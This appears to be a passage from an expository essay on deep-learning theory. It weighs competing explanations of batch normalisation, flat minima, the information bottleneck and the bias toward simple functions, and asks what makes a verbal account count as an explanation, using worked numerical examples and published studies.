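Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. If the gradient changes little over a step, it remains a good guide for the whole step, so engineers can use larger learning rates. They measured how much the gradient changed as they moved the weights along it, and early in training it changed nearly a hundred times less in networks with normalisation than in those without. Three other ways of rescaling the signals sped up training by a similar amount, although they made the signals' distributions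 less stable than in a network with no normalisation.

They supported this with a theorem about adding normalisation to a single layer. If σ is the standard deviation of a neuron's outputs, the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs is at most γ/σ times as large as it would be without normalisation. For example, when γ is 1 and σ is 2, normalisation at least halves the gradient.

This explanation was much more precise than the one it replaced, but new measurements cast doubt on it too. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports smoothness along the path of full-batch training, using a measure for which lower values mean a smoother loss. The measure rose to 2/η with or without batch normalisation, as expected at the edge of stability, yet the network with normalisation still trained faster.

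The new measurements also cast doubt on the old ones. Santurkar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for their image classifier, and their own graph of the smoothness measure hovered around 20 for both networks, which is 2 divided by the learning rate. They found a large difference in a deep linear network by measuring over a distance 30 times the length of a training step, but the difference disappeared over the length of an actual step. The measurement over the longer distance may still help to explain why batch normalisation allows larger learning rates.

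The new account contained a mistake despite its proofs. Santurkar and colleagues claimed in a lemma that batch normalisation puts the starting weights closer to a solution, but *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) gives a counterexample.

Several other accounts are testable. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) reports that at high learning rates, a few signals in the deeper layers grow uncontrollably without normalisation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes some of the benefit to the way normalisation separates the length of a set of weights from its direction.

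*Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization* (Wei, Stokes and Schwab, 2019) derived the largest learning rate at which a normalised network should still converge, and its experiments supported the prediction. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) showed that normalisation can be harmful, because it makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at the start of training. If they grew by 20% per layer, for example, 50 layers would multiply them by about 9,000. This growth limits how deep a simple network can be, which is surprising if normalisation works by making every layer's task more stable.

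Researchers still don't agree on how batch normalisation works, according to *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025). *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the original explanation, internal covariate shift, and the smoothness account complementary, but says the smoothness account is easier to test. Two other introductory texts, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still give internal covariate shift as the problem that batch normalisation solves.

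### Flat minima

The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s. Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived it in 2016, when they found that networks trained with large batches generalised worse and ended in sharper minima. The usual explanation is that the test loss has nearly the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly sideways. If the curvature is λ, a shift of δ raises the test loss at the training minimum by ½λδ². A shift of 0.1 raises it by 0.01 when the curvature is 2 and by 0.5 when the curvature is 100.

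In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change without any change in what a network does. In the two-weight network, the loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero whenever ab is 1. The sharpness at such a point is

a² + b²

The sharpness is 2 if the weights a and b are both 1, and about 100 if a is 10 and b is 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they must generalise equally well. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) describes how the same rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp in networks of ReLU neurons.

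The example also shows the flaw in the usual explanation. Suppose the correct multiplier is 1 in the training data but 1.1 in the test data. The test loss is then ½(0.1)², or 0.005, for both networks. The nearest test minimum is about 0.07 away from the flat network's weights but only 0.01 away from the sharp network's. The sharp network's loss curves more but shifts less, and the two effects cancel out. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) calls the assumption that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss "common but unjustified".

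Some researchers responded with a new definition, *adaptive sharpness*, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. If both weights rise by 1%, ab becomes 1.0201 whether the weights began at 1 and 1 or at 10 and 0.1, so rescaling them no longer changes the measured sharpness.

The first large comparison gave encouraging results. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) recounts that Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared 40 measures in 2019 and found that one based on sharpness correlated best with generalisation. Their networks were trained on small images. In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected that the method of comparison could hide cases in which a measure failed.

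Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, then tested adaptive sharpness on larger, more modern networks. They used a rank correlation, the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error minus the share in which it has the lower.

| Models | How their errors differed | Relation to sharpness |
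|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs | Test error from 21.8% to 37.2% | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 image classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | Error on ImageNet and on more unusual images | No useful prediction on ImageNet; sharper models did better on several sets of unusual images |
| 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned with different random seeds | Similar on ordinary test questions, but from 45% to 95% on one difficult set | A correlation of 0.04 at most |
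| 200 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | All had training error of 1% or less | 0.30 and −0.36 in two comparisons |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | All had training error of 1% or less | −0.68 for one version of sharpness |

A correlation of −0.68 means that the sharper model did better in about 84% of pairs. Sharpness predicted test error well among ResNets trained with the same alterations to their images, but not when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared models across groups trained with different alterations. Sharpness also varied with the learning rate, which improves generalisation in some situations and harms it in others, so a study that varies mainly the learning rate can find a correlation that does not hold elsewhere.

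A simple calculation suggests that no single version of sharpness will work for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average adaptive sharpness is the sum of the sizes of its coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest one. Suppose two solutions fit the same training data, one with coefficients 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the other with four coefficients of ½. The first is flatter by the average measure (1 against 2), but the second is flatter by the worst-case measure (½ against 1). Which solution will generalise better depends on whether the correct answer is determined by a few inputs or by many.

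In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) trained networks to separate two classes of artificial data. They found that tighter boundaries between the classes could make the minimum sharper even when the network generalised perfectly. They concluded that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn and is not a universal sign of poor generalisation.

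The best evidence that flatness helps networks generalise comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights. The method often improves accuracy, but it changes other things besides sharpness, so its success doesn't show that flatness is the cause. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) describes two-layer networks in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, but methods that seek flatness still find good ones. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a finding that the method works about as well when engineers apply it only to the normalisation layers, which is odd if the sharpness of the whole network is what matters.

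### The information bottleneck

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that networks generalise by discarding irrelevant details of their inputs. They described this using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They trained small networks on 4,096 possible inputs, each a pattern of 12 binary digits, so identifying an input took 12 bits. The hidden layers first gained information about the correct answer, then slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, *compression*, to the randomness of the training batches, and thought it was the main reason that networks generalise.

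Mutual information has an exact definition, but the researchers had to estimate it. They divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins and treated all values in the same bin as identical. To see how much the binning matters, suppose a neuron's input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The neuron multiplies its input by a weight w, then applies either tanh, which levels off near −1 and 1, or ReLU. The bins are 0.1 wide.

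| | Outputs when w = 0.5 | Information | Outputs when w = 3 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 bits | −0.99999, −0.995, 0.995, 0.99999 | 1 bit |
| ReLU | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 1.5 bits |

The tanh neuron appears to lose one bit of information as its weight grows because pairs of outputs fall into the same bins. But all four outputs are still different, so you could identify each input from its exact output. The ReLU neuron shows no compression because its positive outputs keep spreading out.

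In 2018, Andrew Saxe and his co-authors found that compression appeared mainly in networks whose activation functions level off at both ends, as tanh does. Linear networks and most ReLU networks did not compress, but many of them generalised well. Full-batch training also produced compression, so the randomness of the batches could not be the cause. Networks could discard information about irrelevant parts of the input, but they did so while learning the relevant parts, not in a separate phase.

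Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied during the paper's public review that their critics had estimated the information badly, and that ReLU networks do compress when the information is measured properly. Later studies with other estimators found compression in some ReLU networks, but did not establish that compression causes generalisation.

In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues explained why the estimates disagreed. In an ordinary network without added noise, the input exactly determines each layer's activity. The true mutual information between them is then usually either infinite or constant throughout training, depending on the kind of input, so it can't show compression. The estimates were measuring how tightly the representations clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little noise to each neuron, which made the mutual information finite and let it change during training. They found that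 it fell when representations of the same class moved closer together.

Clustering does occur, and it resembles the neural collapse that Papyan's team later found in classifiers. But the broad claim that networks generalise because of a separate compression phase has little support. This compression also differs from the compression of network weights used in generalisation bounds.

### The bias towards simple functions

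A fourth verbal explanation, that networks prefer simple functions, has fared much better. It is as vague as the others, because "simple" has many definitions, but researchers turned it into several claims, each with its own definition of "simple" and the conditions under which it applies.

The strictest versions of the claim that networks learn the simplest functions first apply to simplified training. In deep linear networks that start from very small weights, the simplest functions are the strongest patterns in the data. In lazy training, they are the functions with the largest kernel eigenvalues. In rich training, the eigenvalues still matched the order in which networks learned the polynomials that Karkada and colleagues tested.

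The evidence for realistic networks is mostly experimental. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues found that ReLU networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. The same year, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found that a linear classifier could account for nearly all of a network's improvement in the first stage of training.

Another version does not depend on training. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied small random networks with seven binary inputs and found that simple functions appeared over and over. They measured a function's simplicity by how far they could compress its list of answers. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign a yes or no to every possible input, so if all were equally likely, billions of random networks would almost certainly never repeat one. But Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that this bias toward simplicity depends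 on components such as ReLU neurons, and that engineers can build networks that prefer more complicated functions.

The different meanings of simplicity can conflict. Deciding whether a list of 20 binary digits contains an odd number of ones is a task that can be described in one sentence. But changing any digit changes the answer, so the function varies as rapidly as possible and has a very small eigenvalue in the usual kernels. A theory that predicts which functions a network will learn easily has to specify which meaning of simplicity it uses.

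Flatness may be a useful rough sign of simplicity. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that the weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits, so the network has a shorter description. They also recognised that flatness alone was not enough.

Researchers have also tested the preference for simplicity by intervention. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the answer, but the digit was simpler. When they replaced the digits with random ones after training, the networks did little better than guessing, although the photographs still showed the correct answer. The preference for simplicity had kept the networks from using the photographs. This result makes it hard to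 treat simplicity as a general explanation of good performance, since the preference helps only when a simple solution is the right one.

Having so many versions is dangerous because a defender can switch to another when one fails, much as Meehl's psychologists blamed a secondary assumption. The broad idea has been fruitful because it led to specific claims that could fail separately, and each success should be credited to those claims.

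### What makes a verbal account an explanation

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that explaining something requires saying how it would change if someone intervened on the proposed cause. A suitable intervention changes the cause and affects the outcome only through it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. Woodward's account requires a cause that can take different values and some way to tell when it has changed, but it doesn't require an equation.

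By this standard, Dinh's rescaling is an almost perfect experiment, because it changes the sharpness and leaves every output unchanged. Santurkar's noise is a weaker test, since later layers could remove part of the disturbance. Replacing tanh neurons with ReLU neurons shows that compression isn't necessary for generalisation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compression because it changes much else as well.

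Researchers accepted all three explanations before anyone had changed the proposed cause separately from the rest of training. Missing numbers were not the main reason the explanations failed. Ioffe and Szegedy gave precise figures for speed and accuracy, but did not clearly define their proposed cause. Sharpness and mutual information had exact definitions, but sharpness depended on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting the outputs, and the experimenters studying mutual information were measuring something else.

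Numbers still helped to expose the mistakes. Santurkar and colleagues could test the original account of batch normalisation with a directional prediction, that less stable inputs should slow training down. A directional prediction would have been less useful against their own account. There, the agreement between the measured value of 20 and the predicted 2/η suggested that the smoothness was the same with and without normalisation.

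An exact relationship can also be worthless. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) parodies explanations that researchers fit to one phenomenon after seeing it. It invents a theory that test performance depends on how many of a network's weights are prime numbers after rounding, and the number of primes closely tracks test performance in published examples of double descent and grokking. Dinh's rescaling would undermine this theory too, because doubling the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halving those in the next can change the number of primes without changing any output.

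Jeffares and van der Schaar also question which phenomena deserve an explanation. Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and grokking occurs mainly on small artificial datasets. Their other example is the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which says that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task equally well by itself. Experiments support it, but nobody has a practical way to find the small network before training the large one. Jeffares and van der Schaar think such phenomena are worth studying only if the results improve broader theories. For example, researchers studying grokking found a numerical fault in a standard function and developed a more stable version.

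This warning about priorities is sensible, though it is hard to know in advance which puzzle will lead to something useful. It also distinguishes a result's importance from its precision. Liu's law for the delay in grokking gives a definite exponent for something engineers rarely see, whereas batch normalisation has been in everyday use for a decade without an agreed explanation.

Requiring an equation for every claim could make matters worse. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise *mathiness*, the use of mathematics to impress readers rather than to clarify an argument. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, which included an unnecessary theorem whose proof was wrong. They accept that researchers need to share intuitions before they can test them, and they admit presenting speculation as explanation in their own work. They recommend following the example of the paper that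 introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. That paper includes lengthy speculation about a connection with sexual reproduction, but confines it to a section labelled "Motivation".
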